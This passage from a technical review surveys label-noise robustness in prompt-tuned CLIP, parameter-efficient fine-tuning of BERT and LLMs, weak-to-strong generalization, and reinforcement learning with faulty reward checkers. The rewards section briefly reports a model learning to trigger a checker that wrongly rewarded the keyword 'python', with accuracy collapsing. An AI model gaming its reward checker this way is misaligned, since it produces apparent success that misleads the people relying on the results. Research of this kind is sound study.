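The boxer photo above had probabilities of 95.2% for boxer, 4.7% for beagle and 0.03% for Siamese. If its label is "Siamese", the three gradients under cross-entropy are 0.952, 0.047 and −1.000. Gradient descent moves against them, so it strongly lowers the boxer similarity and strongly raises the Siamese one. Absolute error multiplies all three gradients by 2 × 0.0003, or about 0.0006, so the similarities barely change. The table shows the sum of the absolute values of the three gradients for each possible label.

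| Label on the boxer photo | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Boxer (correct) | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| Beagle (wrong but plausible) | 1.91 | 0.18 |
| Siamese (wrong and implausible) | 2.00 | 0.0013 |

Absolute error reverses the imbalance, so the correct label now pulls about 140 times as hard as "Siamese".

The "beagle" label pulls as hard as the correct one, to two digits. The total pull under absolute error is 4p_y(1 − p_y), which has the same value for p and 1 − p, so when two classes share nearly all the probability, a label for either pulls about equally hard. Absolute error therefore protects well against absurd labels, but between two lookalike classes, the more frequent label tends to win.

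Absolute error also gives little weight to correct labels that the model rates as improbable, so the networks that Zhang and Sabuncu trained from scratch learned very slowly with it. Pan and colleagues report that it converges quickly in prompt learning, presumably because the pretrained model's predictions are reasonable from the start. On EuroSAT, where those initial predictions are poor, the closely related generalised cross-entropy reached 12.10% accuracy at 75% asymmetric noise, compared with 17.43% for ordinary cross-entropy.

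Pan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified two-class model, a prompt trained with absolute error will with high probability have no higher test loss than one trained with cross-entropy. Both prompts use the same frozen encoders, so the proof concerns the choice of loss and not the benefit of freezing.

### Sorting the labels

Training with absolute error reduces what the prompt learns from correct labels too, so NLPrompt uses it only for images whose labels look doubtful. It finds them with optimal transport, a method for matching two sets with the least total mismatch. Here it matches images to classes, and the mismatch is larger when an image's vector is less similar to the class's text vector. Every class must also receive an equal share of the images. With 592 photos and 37 breeds, each breed receives 16 photos' worth, even if CLIP alone would assign forty to one of them.

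If the matched class agrees with the label, NLPrompt treats the image as clean and trains on it with cross-entropy. If they disagree, it still trains on the image with its given label, but uses absolute error.

The equal shares help the filter in these experiments because the researchers drew 16 images from each class before corrupting the labels. The shares therefore match the true class sizes, which the corrupted labels no longer show. A dataset from the web may not be balanced, and Pan and colleagues leave unbalanced data to future work.

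Even with this help, the filter correctly classified labels as clean or noisy only 75% of the time on Caltech101, 62% on Flowers102 and 60% on DTD. Checking each label against CLIP's zero-shot prediction was only about four to five points less accurate. JoAPR's filter scored between 50% and 52%, about what guessing would achieve if half the labels were wrong.

An ablation on Flowers102 tests the effects of the loss and the filter separately, using the larger ViT-B/16 encoder and symmetric noise. All four variants train a prompt on frozen encoders.

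| Training | 10% noise | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all images | 92.71 | 86.92 | 79.36 | 57.61 |
| Absolute error on all images | 88.47 | 89.07 | 85.20 | 80.87 |
| Cross-entropy on "clean" images only | 84.77 | 84.53 | 81.60 | 77.60 |
| NLPrompt | 96.87 | 93.44 | 92.30 | 85.38 |

At 70% noise, switching the loss to absolute error adds 23 points, and the filter adds another 4.5. At 10% noise, the switch alone loses four points, but the filter more than recovers them by restoring cross-entropy for the labels it classifies as clean. Discarding the doubtful images is a bad idea when noise is low, because many of them have correct labels.

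Pan and colleagues also trained with absolute error on only the images the filter had marked "noisy". Accuracy at 10% noise was 90.17%, higher than with absolute error on all the images. They take this as support for the filter. However, a perfect filter would have left only wrong labels to learn from, so a better explanation may be that the actual filter also flags many correctly labelled images that are difficult for CLIP but useful for training.

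Li and colleagues got similar or better results without any filter. Their method passes the similarities through the softmax twice before computing cross-entropy. The second softmax receives numbers between 0 and 1, so it cannot produce an extreme probability, and the loss for one image can vary by at most 1 however many classes there are. When the model gives a class other than the labeled one a very high probability, the gradient is nearly zero, much as with absolute error. Over nine datasets with 80% symmetric noise, the double softmax averaged 74.22% and their own run of NLPrompt averaged 68.82%. With 40% asymmetric noise, the averages were 79.25% and 77.73%, against 54.80% for plain prompt tuning.

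### Three quarters of the labels wrong

Pan and colleagues tested noise rates of up to 75%. In their asymmetric noise, every mislabeled example gets the label of the next class on the list, so at 75% that wrong label is three times as common as the right one within each class. The table gives their results for plain prompt tuning and NLPrompt at that rate, beside the zero-shot accuracies that Wu and colleagues reported.

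| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Plain, symmetric | NLPrompt, symmetric | Plain, asymmetric | NLPrompt, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 86.29 | 46.90 | 86.70 | 20.33 | 81.07 |
| OxfordPets | 85.77 | 24.60 | 70.77 | 14.90 | 48.60 |
| Flowers102 | 66.14 | 37.17 | 76.80 | 12.60 | 55.33 |
| UCF101 | 61.46 | 26.30 | 60.53 | 13.17 | 49.27 |
| DTD | 42.32 | 17.27 | 39.80 | 11.70 | 28.37 |

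With three quarters of the labels wrong, NLPrompt beats plain prompt tuning on all five datasets under both symmetric and asymmetric noise, usually by a very wide margin. But it clearly beats zero-shot CLIP only on Flowers102 under symmetric noise, and it does worse than zero-shot CLIP on every dataset under asymmetric noise. Someone who knew the labels were this noisy would mostly do better to use zero-shot CLIP than to train on them.

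Plain prompt tuning does so badly under asymmetric noise because it learns to predict the labels it is given, and most of them name the wrong class. Resistance to memorisation does not help with that. NLPrompt's remaining accuracy has to come from CLIP's prior knowledge.

The method is more useful at moderate noise. At 50% symmetric noise, it beats zero-shot CLIP on four of the five datasets and falls about a point short on Pets, while plain prompt tuning beats zero-shot CLIP only on Flowers102.

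### Noise that depends on the image

Symmetric and asymmetric noise don't depend on the individual photo. In practice, a blurry photo of a boxer is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Such errors are called instance-dependent. *Dual Polarity Prompts with Stochastic Entropy Perturbation for Label Noise* (Hu, Nagarajan and colleagues, British Machine Vision Conference, 2025) tested both symmetric and instance-dependent noise at rates up to 80%.

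The DP-SEP method trains two soft prompts. The positive prompt is an ordinary CoOp prompt. The negative prompt has its own learned vectors and shuffles the class names so that each class gets another class's name. Training pushes an image towards the positive description of its labelled class and away from the negative one. A second component adds random perturbations to the loss to discourage overconfidence.

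The baseline is prompt tuning as in Wu and colleagues' paper. These are some of the results at 80% noise:

| Dataset | Baseline, symmetric | DP-SEP, symmetric | Baseline, instance-dependent | DP-SEP, instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.18 | 63.02 | 53.73 | 62.95 |
| Caltech101 | 83.29 | 92.76 | 82.63 | 92.54 |
| OxfordPets | 50.43 | 83.54 | 29.27 | 82.46 |
| Flowers102 | 36.82 | 70.20 | 36.17 | 69.73 |
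| DTD | 35.80 | 43.14 | 30.15 | 41.90 |

The baseline fails mainly on Pets, Flowers102 and DTD, and mostly at noise above 50%. On Caltech101 it stays surprisingly accurate even at 80% noise. Instance-dependent noise is barely worse for it than symmetric noise, except on Pets, where accuracy is 21 points lower. That fits Wu and colleagues' finding that plausible wrong labels are only slightly more harmful than random ones, at least until they become the majority.

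With symmetric noise at a low rate of 12.5%, the baseline beats DP-SEP on Flowers102, DTD and, narrowly, UCF101, although Hu and colleagues write that their method is consistently ahead. They also report two baseline scores for Pets at 65% noise, 56.93% and 64.81%. Using the higher one reduces DP-SEP's average gain at that noise rate from 11.2 points to about 10.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the pair of prompts and their losses. On Pets with 80% symmetric noise, these raise accuracy from 50.43% to 82.91% without the random perturbations. The perturbations alone reach 53.26%. The encoders stay frozen throughout, so a frozen model's accuracy on the same labels can be 50% or 83% depending on the prompts and losses used with it.

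### Correcting labels instead of discounting them

*TecoPrompt* (Shao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) is one of two newer methods that try to recover the right label. It uses the same optimal-transport matching as NLPrompt, repeats it every epoch, and replaces a label only if the matching has produced the same alternative, with enough confidence, for eight epochs in a row. On Pets, averaged over four noise rates, replacing labels after a single epoch gave 80.59% accuracy, which is worse than not replacing them (84.67%), while waiting eight epochs gave 86.96%.

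With 50% noise on Pets, 296 of the 592 labels were wrong. TecoPrompt changed 234 labels. It corrected 222 wrong labels, made six correct labels wrong, and replaced six wrong labels with other wrong ones. This left 80 errors and reduced the noise rate from 50% to about 13.5%. At 75% asymmetric noise on the same dataset, TecoPrompt scored 75.3%, compared with 48.6% for NLPrompt, but it was still ten points below zero-shot CLIP.

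*Model the Annotation, Not the Noise* (Geng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SACP, which estimates how likely each class is to receive each label. As an invented example, suppose that a photo labeled "beagle" has, judging by the image alone, a 95% chance of showing a boxer and a 5% chance of showing a beagle. If annotators label 40% of boxers and 60% of beagles "beagle", Bayes' rule compares 0.95 × 0.4 with 0.05 × 0.6 and still gives boxer a probability of about 93%. SACP trains the prompt on these probabilities instead of the labels.

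At 50% asymmetric noise on Pets, SACP scored 89.50%, above zero-shot CLIP. The next best method, from *Noise-aware few-shot learning through bi-directional multi-view prompt alignment* (2026), scored 79.33%, and plain prompt tuning scored 38.73%. The plain prompt tuning score matches Pan and colleagues' to two decimal places, so it presumably comes from their 200-epoch run, whereas SACP trained for 50 epochs. Some of SACP's lead over plain prompt tuning may come from stopping earlier. SACP is designed to model instance-dependent errors, but its tests with synthetic noise use only symmetric and asymmetric noise.

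### Errors that real annotation produced

Food101N is a collection of about 310,000 web photos of 101 dishes, with the original label errors left in. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, plain prompt tuning reached 69.50% accuracy, prompt tuning with generalised cross-entropy 71.32%, JoAPR 72.57% and NLPrompt 76.46%. Geng and colleagues report 77.66% for SACP with 16 images per class, and Shao and colleagues report 78.67% for TecoPrompt.

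The gains look modest next to zero-shot CLIP, which scored 77.31% with the same image encoder on the related Food101 dataset in Wu and colleagues' paper. If zero-shot CLIP does about as well on these test images, plain prompt tuning and NLPrompt both did worse than no training, and the best method gained little more than a percentage point. Food101 was already a weak case for prompt tuning with its original labels, so these results may reflect CLIP's existing ability to recognize food more than the effects of real label noise in general.

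Hu and colleagues also tested Food101N and got much lower scores, 61.61% for their baseline and 64.51% for DP-SEP. On WebVision, another dataset with labels from the web, the baseline scored 73.55% and DP-SEP 75.58%. With these real labeling errors, DP-SEP led by two or three points, compared with an average of 17 at 80% symmetric noise. Plain prompt tuning collapses under very heavy artificial noise, but it shows no comparable collapse on these two datasets.

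### Whether clean labels make freezing unnecessary

Freezing the pretrained weights would offer little protection if a filter could remove every wrong label. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with the original labels, fine-tuning the text encoder scored 3.5 points lower than prompt tuning on Pets and slightly higher on UCF101.

Existing filters don't clean labels that thoroughly. TecoPrompt left about 13.5% of the Pets labels wrong after cleaning, and at 12.5% noise the fine-tuned text encoder was already 14 points behind prompt tuning on Pets and four points behind on UCF101. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the errors that remain after cleaning are probably not random. Many will be on photos that CLIP itself misclassifies, and a frozen model offers no obvious protection against those errors.

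An experiment that trains the text encoder with absolute error, or on labels corrected by a filter, is still missing. NLPrompt, DP-SEP, TecoPrompt, SACP and the double softmax all improve on plain prompt tuning while keeping CLIP's encoders frozen, so their gains come from the added loss, filter or prompts. A bounded loss might also protect an unfrozen encoder from noisy labels. Hu and colleagues describe DeFT, a 2024 method, as first using positive and negative prompts to find wrong labels and then training in a second stage. With detection done separately, the second stage does not have to freeze the model.

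There also seems to be no published test of this kind on a newer vision-language model. The 2026 papers still use CLIP, mostly with the 2021 ResNet-50 encoder, and Li and colleagues leave large vision-language models to future work. If a model had better prior knowledge, its predictions would disagree with wrong labels more reliably, which should help every method that relies on such disagreement. But its zero-shot accuracy would also be higher, and training on noisy labels has to beat that accuracy.

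## Label-noise experiments on language models, and how full fine-tuning compares

Kim and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on a language model, a comparison missing from the main CLIP experiments. Their results suggest that freezing the pretrained model explains less of prompt tuning's robustness. Full fine-tuning usually reached about the same accuracy on noisy labels as prompt tuning, then lost much of it as training continued.

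### Five ways to train BERT

Kim and colleagues used BERT, a language model from Google that turns a sentence into vectors for a classifier. The base version has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. Full fine-tuning trains all of them. The other four methods train much less:

- Adapters are small extra networks inside each layer.
- BitFit trains only BERT's biases, the constants that it adds after multiplying by a weight matrix.
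- LoRA has rank 4 here and changes two of the attention matrices in each layer.
- The prompt method adds 20 learned vectors in every layer.

The paper reports that the trainable share of parameters is 0.455% for adapters, 0.111% for LoRA, 0.078% for BitFit and 0.024% for prompts. The prompt figure looks too low, because 20 vectors of 768 parameters in each of 12 layers come to about 184,000, or 0.17% of BERT-base. That is more than LoRA's 0.111%, so it isn't safe to assume that prompts did well because they had the least capacity.

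All five methods also train a new classifier with one weight vector per class, so a wrong label can directly change a single class's vector, as in a linear probe. Any robustness that prompts show on BERT must therefore come from something other than the fixed class names used in CLIP.

The two main datasets are SST-5, the set of film-review sentences, and BANKING77, a set of short customer questions to a bank sorted into 77 intents. Each run lasts 20 epochs. Kim and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each method, from a range ten times higher for the PEFT methods than for full fine-tuning. This is normal practice, but it means that 20 epochs isn't the same amount of training for every method.

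### Peak accuracy and the decline after it

For each noisy run, Kim and colleagues report the peak test accuracy and the average over the last few epochs. These are the results with 60% symmetric noise, next to the accuracy with clean labels.

| Method | SST-5, clean | SST-5, peak | SST-5, average | BANKING77, clean | BANKING77, peak | BANKING77, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 53.4 | 47.9 | 35.5 | 92.9 | 78.2 | 58.5 |
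| Adapters | 53.3 | 47.2 | 38.1 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 67.1 |
| BitFit | 53.0 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 92.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| LoRA | 53.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 93.0 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| Prompts | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 77.2 |

On SST-5, prompt tuning finishes 10 points ahead of full fine-tuning but peaks slightly lower, so its whole advantage comes from avoiding the late decline. On BANKING77, prompt tuning leads by 5 points at the peak and by almost 19 at the end, so about a quarter of its final lead existed before the decline.

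The paper covers six noisy settings on each of the two datasets. Prompts have the higher average in all twelve, while full fine-tuning has the higher peak in eight. In ten of the twelve, the peaks are within two points of each other.

Reaching the peak would require perfect early stopping, so the average is a fairer guide for someone who trains for a fixed time. But using a small set of checked labels to decide when to stop would probably get fairly close to the peak, which would remove most of the reason to prefer prompts on SST-5.

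Two further datasets show how much can depend on stopping in time. On TREC, a set of questions, full fine-tuning with 60% symmetric noise peaked at 90.2% and averaged 55.9% at the end. BitFit went from 92.1% to 91.9%. On 20Newsgroups, full fine-tuning had the highest peak of the four plain methods tested, 62.3%, and the lowest average, 37.6%. (Kim and colleagues did not report prompts on these two.)

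The adapter results are some evidence against the idea that freezing itself protects a model. Adapters keep every pretrained weight frozen, yet their performance on SST-5 declines almost as much as that of full fine-tuning. They also have the most trainable parameters of the four PEFT methods, which fits the capacity explanation better. But that explanation doesn't consistently predict how the other methods rank, since BitFit trains fewer parameters than LoRA but declines more on SST-5 and much less on TREC.

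The results were similar with BERT-large, which is three times the size. On SST-5, full fine-tuning peaked at 48.6% and averaged 37.0%, while prompts peaked at 49.7% and averaged 45.1%.

### Wrong labels with a pattern

Prompts do less well with systematic label errors than with symmetric noise. The next table shows results under 40% asymmetric noise, which again changes labels from each class to the next on the list.

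| Method | SST-5, peak | SST-5, average | BANKING77, peak | BANKING77, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 46.1 | 37.4 | 66.9 | 54.6 |
| Adapters | 48.1 | 38.0 | 65.3 | 56.2 |
| BitFit | 48.9 | 42.1 | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| LoRA | 47.2 | 41.8 | 64.5 | 61.8 |
| Prompts | 46.1 | 41.7 | 61.6 | 58.9 |

On BANKING77, the ranking depends on when training stops. Full fine-tuning has the best peak, more than five points above prompts, but the worst average. It would be the better choice with good early stopping, but otherwise BitFit would be.

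Kim and colleagues also tested instance-dependent noise on SST-5. They trained a classifier on the correct labels, then changed some labels to the classifier's second choice, most often where it did not clearly separate the top two classes. At a noise rate of 40%, prompts still averaged higher than full fine-tuning (46.2% against 43.9%). At 60%, the averages were practically equal (38.8% and 38.9%), and full fine-tuning had the higher peak (44.8% against 42.8%).

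This is roughly what one would expect, because at 60% noise most labels are plausible but wrong, and resisting memorisation no longer helps. The same is true of plain prompt tuning on CLIP under 75% asymmetric noise.

### Learning less from the correct labels

Kim and colleagues' second finding is that limited capacity also hinders learning from correct labels. They base this on the training loss for the correctly labelled examples alone. When the dataset also contained wrong labels, the PEFT methods ended with a much higher loss on these examples than they did on a clean dataset.

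The loss is a doubtful measure of whether a method has learned the pattern. If a model learned the pattern in SST-5 perfectly under 60% symmetric noise and memorised nothing, it would give the correct class a probability of 0.4 and each of the other four 0.15, matching their shares in the data. Its loss on a correctly labelled sentence would be −log 0.4, or about 0.92, even though it always ranked the right class first. Full fine-tuning can get a lower loss by memorising the correct labels along with the wrong ones, which doesn't help on new sentences. The small methods' lower peaks on BANKING77 under asymmetric noise are better evidence that they missed something.

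CleaR (short for clean routing) tries to limit the harm from label noise by keeping doubtful examples away from the trainable parts. An invented example is the question "Where is my new card?" with the label "exchange rate".

1. CleaR first trains on everything for a warm-up of between 3 and 10 epochs. Networks tend to fit correct labels first, so the card question probably still has a high loss.
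2. It fits two bell curves to the losses from the previous epoch. The probability p that an example belongs to the low-loss curve serves as its chance of having a correct label.
3. For each layer separately, it switches on the trained module with probability γp, where γ is a cap between 0.5 and 1. A layer whose module is off uses only its pretrained weights.
4. The example then updates the modules that were on, and the classifier.
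5. A second loss term pulls the model's prediction towards the average of its earlier predictions for the same example, since random switching would otherwise make training unstable.

With γ = 0.8 and 12 layers, an example with p = 0.95 trains about nine modules on average, while the card question would train about one if its p were 0.1. At test time, CleaR treats every input as clean.

Kim and colleagues tried other ways of switching the adapters on and off to see which part of the procedure mattered. They ran this comparison on SST-5 with 60% symmetric noise and without the second loss term.

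| Routing | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 40.0 |
| Random | 47.5 | 40.5 |
| Modules on only for examples judged clean | 48.1 | 44.2 |
| CleaR's probabilities | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| Reversed, favouring doubtful examples | 46.9 | 34.3 |

Random switching has almost no effect, so the gain comes from distinguishing likely errors from likely correct labels. A hard cut-off does worse than a probability, perhaps because it makes no allowance for wrong estimates. Adding back the second loss term raises CleaR to 50.4% and 49.7%.

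Freezing keeps the pretrained weights intact so that a layer can fall back on them when its module is off, but it doesn't seem necessary for resisting noise. Kim and colleagues also combined full fine-tuning with Co-teaching, an older method in which two models train side by side and each picks low-loss examples for the other. That combination peaked at 50.1% and averaged 46.1%, the same average as plain LoRA and a higher peak. Adapters with Co-teaching peaked at 50.3% and averaged 45.9%, so freezing the pretrained weights made little difference when both used Co-teaching.

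There are two caveats. Co-teaching used the true noise rate, which a practitioner would have to guess. Of the PEFT methods, adapters had the smallest advantage over full fine-tuning to begin with, so prompts or LoRA might have kept some of theirs. CleaR's adapters still scored more than three points higher than both.

### When LoRA gives no protection

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests models that generate text, but it does not include prompt tuning. The researchers trained all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 and used LoRA on 4-bit compressed versions of Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were judging whether Yelp reviews are positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

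In these experiments, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples were corrupted in one of three ways. Label noise flips the sentiment label, or replaces the answer or translation with an unrelated one. The other two kinds of noise add typing mistakes or grammar mistakes to the input and leave the target unchanged.

Mistakes in the input did almost no harm, lowering the score by more than a point in only one of 54 combinations of model, task and noise. Wrong targets did far more harm, as the accuracies on Yelp reviews show.

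| Model | Parameters trained | Clean | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | LoRA | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | LoRA | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 |

Qwen2, the model with the largest drop, was trained with its original weights frozen. It differs from GPT-2 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained GPT-2 with LoRA. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning, and the researchers conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

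The researchers picked the examples for those flips by their influence on the model; flipping randomly chosen ones left GPT-2 at 82.3%. The comparison is therefore better evidence about damaging errors than about symmetric noise, where Kim and colleagues found their biggest gaps.

A difference of a point or two is also meaningless here, because results vary so much by chance. When the researchers repeated the Llama-2 run at 40% noise with three other random seeds, they got accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, the last far below the 50% expected from guessing. With two classes and 40% of the labels flipped, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only three to two, and apparently the initial parameter values or the order of the examples can tip the result either way.

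LoRA was also much larger in these runs. For Llama-2 on the Yelp reviews, it had rank 32 and changed seven matrices in every layer, so it had about 80 million trainable parameters for 10,000 reviews. Kim and colleagues' LoRA for BERT had about 147,000. If small capacity protects a model, a LoRA with 80 million parameters should give little protection.

The researchers also compared the internal vectors of models trained on clean and noisy data. The vectors stayed very similar in the early layers and diverged mostly in the later ones, which carry more information about the task. GPT-2's early layers mostly didn't change even though they were free to, so freezing them would protect layers that wrong labels barely affect.

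### Strong students of weak teachers

Language models can show some robustness to noisy labels even when all their weights are fine-tuned. The best-known example is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models on labels from much smaller ones. They intended this as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, but it is also a large experiment on label noise.

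It starts with a small model, trained on correct labels from half of a dataset. The small model then labels the other half, making mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments they updated all of the student's parameters. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

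The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher exactly would recover none of it.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The share recovered ranged from nearly zero to above 40% on chess puzzles, and was usually about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

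Here too, when the student was much stronger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. It can't have been memorising repeated examples, so Burns and colleagues think it was learning to predict the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when true accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on the chatbot comparisons. In 2025, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derived error bounds that also support not training the student for too long.

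Burns and colleagues tried to limit how fine-tuning changed the model. LoRA gave no improvement at any rank they tested, and neither did training a linear probe before the whole model, a technique meant to protect the pretrained features. These were preliminary trials without much tuning, so they are weak evidence against freezing, but they cover the same kind of comparison as Kim and colleagues' experiments, with label errors from a real source.

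Linear probes on frozen models followed much the same trends as full fine-tuning, but with lower accuracy. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels averaged 72%, and full fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the whole model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct labels, the probe reached 78%. Updating every weight on faulty labels had therefore made the features better suited to the real task, which is evidence against the idea that pretrained features need protection from label noise.

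Capacity doesn't easily explain these results either. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more parameters for imitating them. Capacity seems to matter mainly when training is long enough for a model to use it. Training here was short, at most two epochs on the language tasks, and a longer run might have reversed the result.

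The kind of error mattered. In a test with linear probes on frozen features, Burns and colleagues built teachers whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly, and the students hardly improved on them. When they replaced those mistakes with random flips at the same error rate, the students did much better than their labels. In another test they mislabelled the longest examples in a dataset. Length is easy for a model to detect, and the model learned those errors much faster than a weak model's natural ones.

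That may be why generalised cross-entropy, which helped CLIP against random noise, gave no improvement here. The most useful change was a loss whose target mixes the teacher's label with the student's own current prediction, rounded to yes or no. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like the better CLIP methods, this loss relies on the student's pretrained knowledge, but it leaves all the weights free to change.

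Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, though not with soft prompts. They put five labelled examples in the prompt and did no training. Small students did poorly with weak labels in the prompt. For the largest students, prompting worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of labels, and sometimes better, but fine-tuning with the self-trusting loss generally beat prompting. They suspect that prompting had an unfair advantage because the pretraining data probably included similar tasks.

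### Random and faulty rewards

Another case is reinforcement learning, where a common way to improve a model's reasoning is to let it write several answers to a problem, have a program check each one, and give those that pass a reward of 1. In the most common version, GRPO, the training step subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This makes answers that score above average more likely and the rest less likely.

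Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of what happens when the checker is wrong. Write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong answers that it accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of right answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, an answer whose true reward is r* receives on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group average removes the first term, which is the same for every answer, and leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If both error rates are 40%, J is 0.2, so the signal is weak but still points in the right direction. When both rates are 50%, the signal is zero, and above 50% it reverses.

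Experiments roughly agree with this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, even with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. It reached 75.85% with no flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, which the formula doesn't predict.

These runs trained the language model's own weights. The survey doesn't separate full fine-tuning from LoRA, so it can't show whether a small update would have been safer. It does show that a model can tolerate a lot of random error in its rewards even when its backbone isn't frozen.

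The mistakes real checkers make are less random. Programs that compare an answer with a reference tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected format, while language models that act as judges tend to accept wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.50.

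*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to correct for wrong rejections. A small language model rechecks answers that the rule-based checker rejected, and training uses the estimated error rate to adjust the update. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

Errors that match the model's own mistakes are harder to correct. When researchers replaced 10% of the reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced, accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points, and when they replaced all of them, it fell by 9.8 points. The correction for random errors failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rate. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are worse still. In a set of simple arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python" cut accuracy from 85.6%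 to 0.6%.

Even rewards that carry no information can improve a model's accuracy. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes this finding to Shao and others (2025), a different group from the one behind TecoPrompt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from abilities the model already had. One proposed cause is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a single update can shift the model's probabilities. Random rewards favour no answer on average, so their effects should mostly cancel without clipping, but clipping may cause them to strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For this model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation*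 (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

The main objection is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment with random rewards, rewards for wrong answers only, and rewards for matching a wrong majority answer. Gupta and Joshi summarise the evidence for contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also argues that the faulty rewards cause the model to recall memorised answers.

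Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards, since Gupta and Joshi also cite such gains on models outside the Qwen family. In the original experiments, though, Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition.

Memorised test answers could make almost any training signal look harmless. The problem may be widespread, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing on benchmarks newer than the model and adding a baseline run with random rewards, to show how much of any gain depends on a correct signal.

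## Tests with misleading cues and shifted data

A model has to memorise random label errors one by one, which is hard with few trainable parameters. But a spurious cue is a single pattern that predicts thousands of correct labels, so a very small change to the model may be enough to learn it.

The best-known test is Waterbirds, in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land.

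| Group | Training images | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |

A rule that ignores the bird gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) right but gets all 240 images in the two minority groups wrong.

Average accuracy can hide this failure even on test data. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set when they compute the average. The background rule would therefore still score about 95%. For this reason they also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

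$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} \; P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{group } g)$$

Here ŷ is the model's prediction and y the correct label. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

The 240 exceptions are the only evidence against the rule in the training images. A model that relies on the background cannot distinguish a duck in a forest from a mislabelled photo. Absolute error and similar losses protect CLIP from wrong labels by giving less weight to images whose labels the model assigns a low probability, so they would presumably give less weight to the duck too.

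### Less fitting, more reliance on the cue

Sagawa and colleagues fully fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest current loss. They also tried to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by training for a single epoch. These are the worst-group accuracies on test images.

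| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
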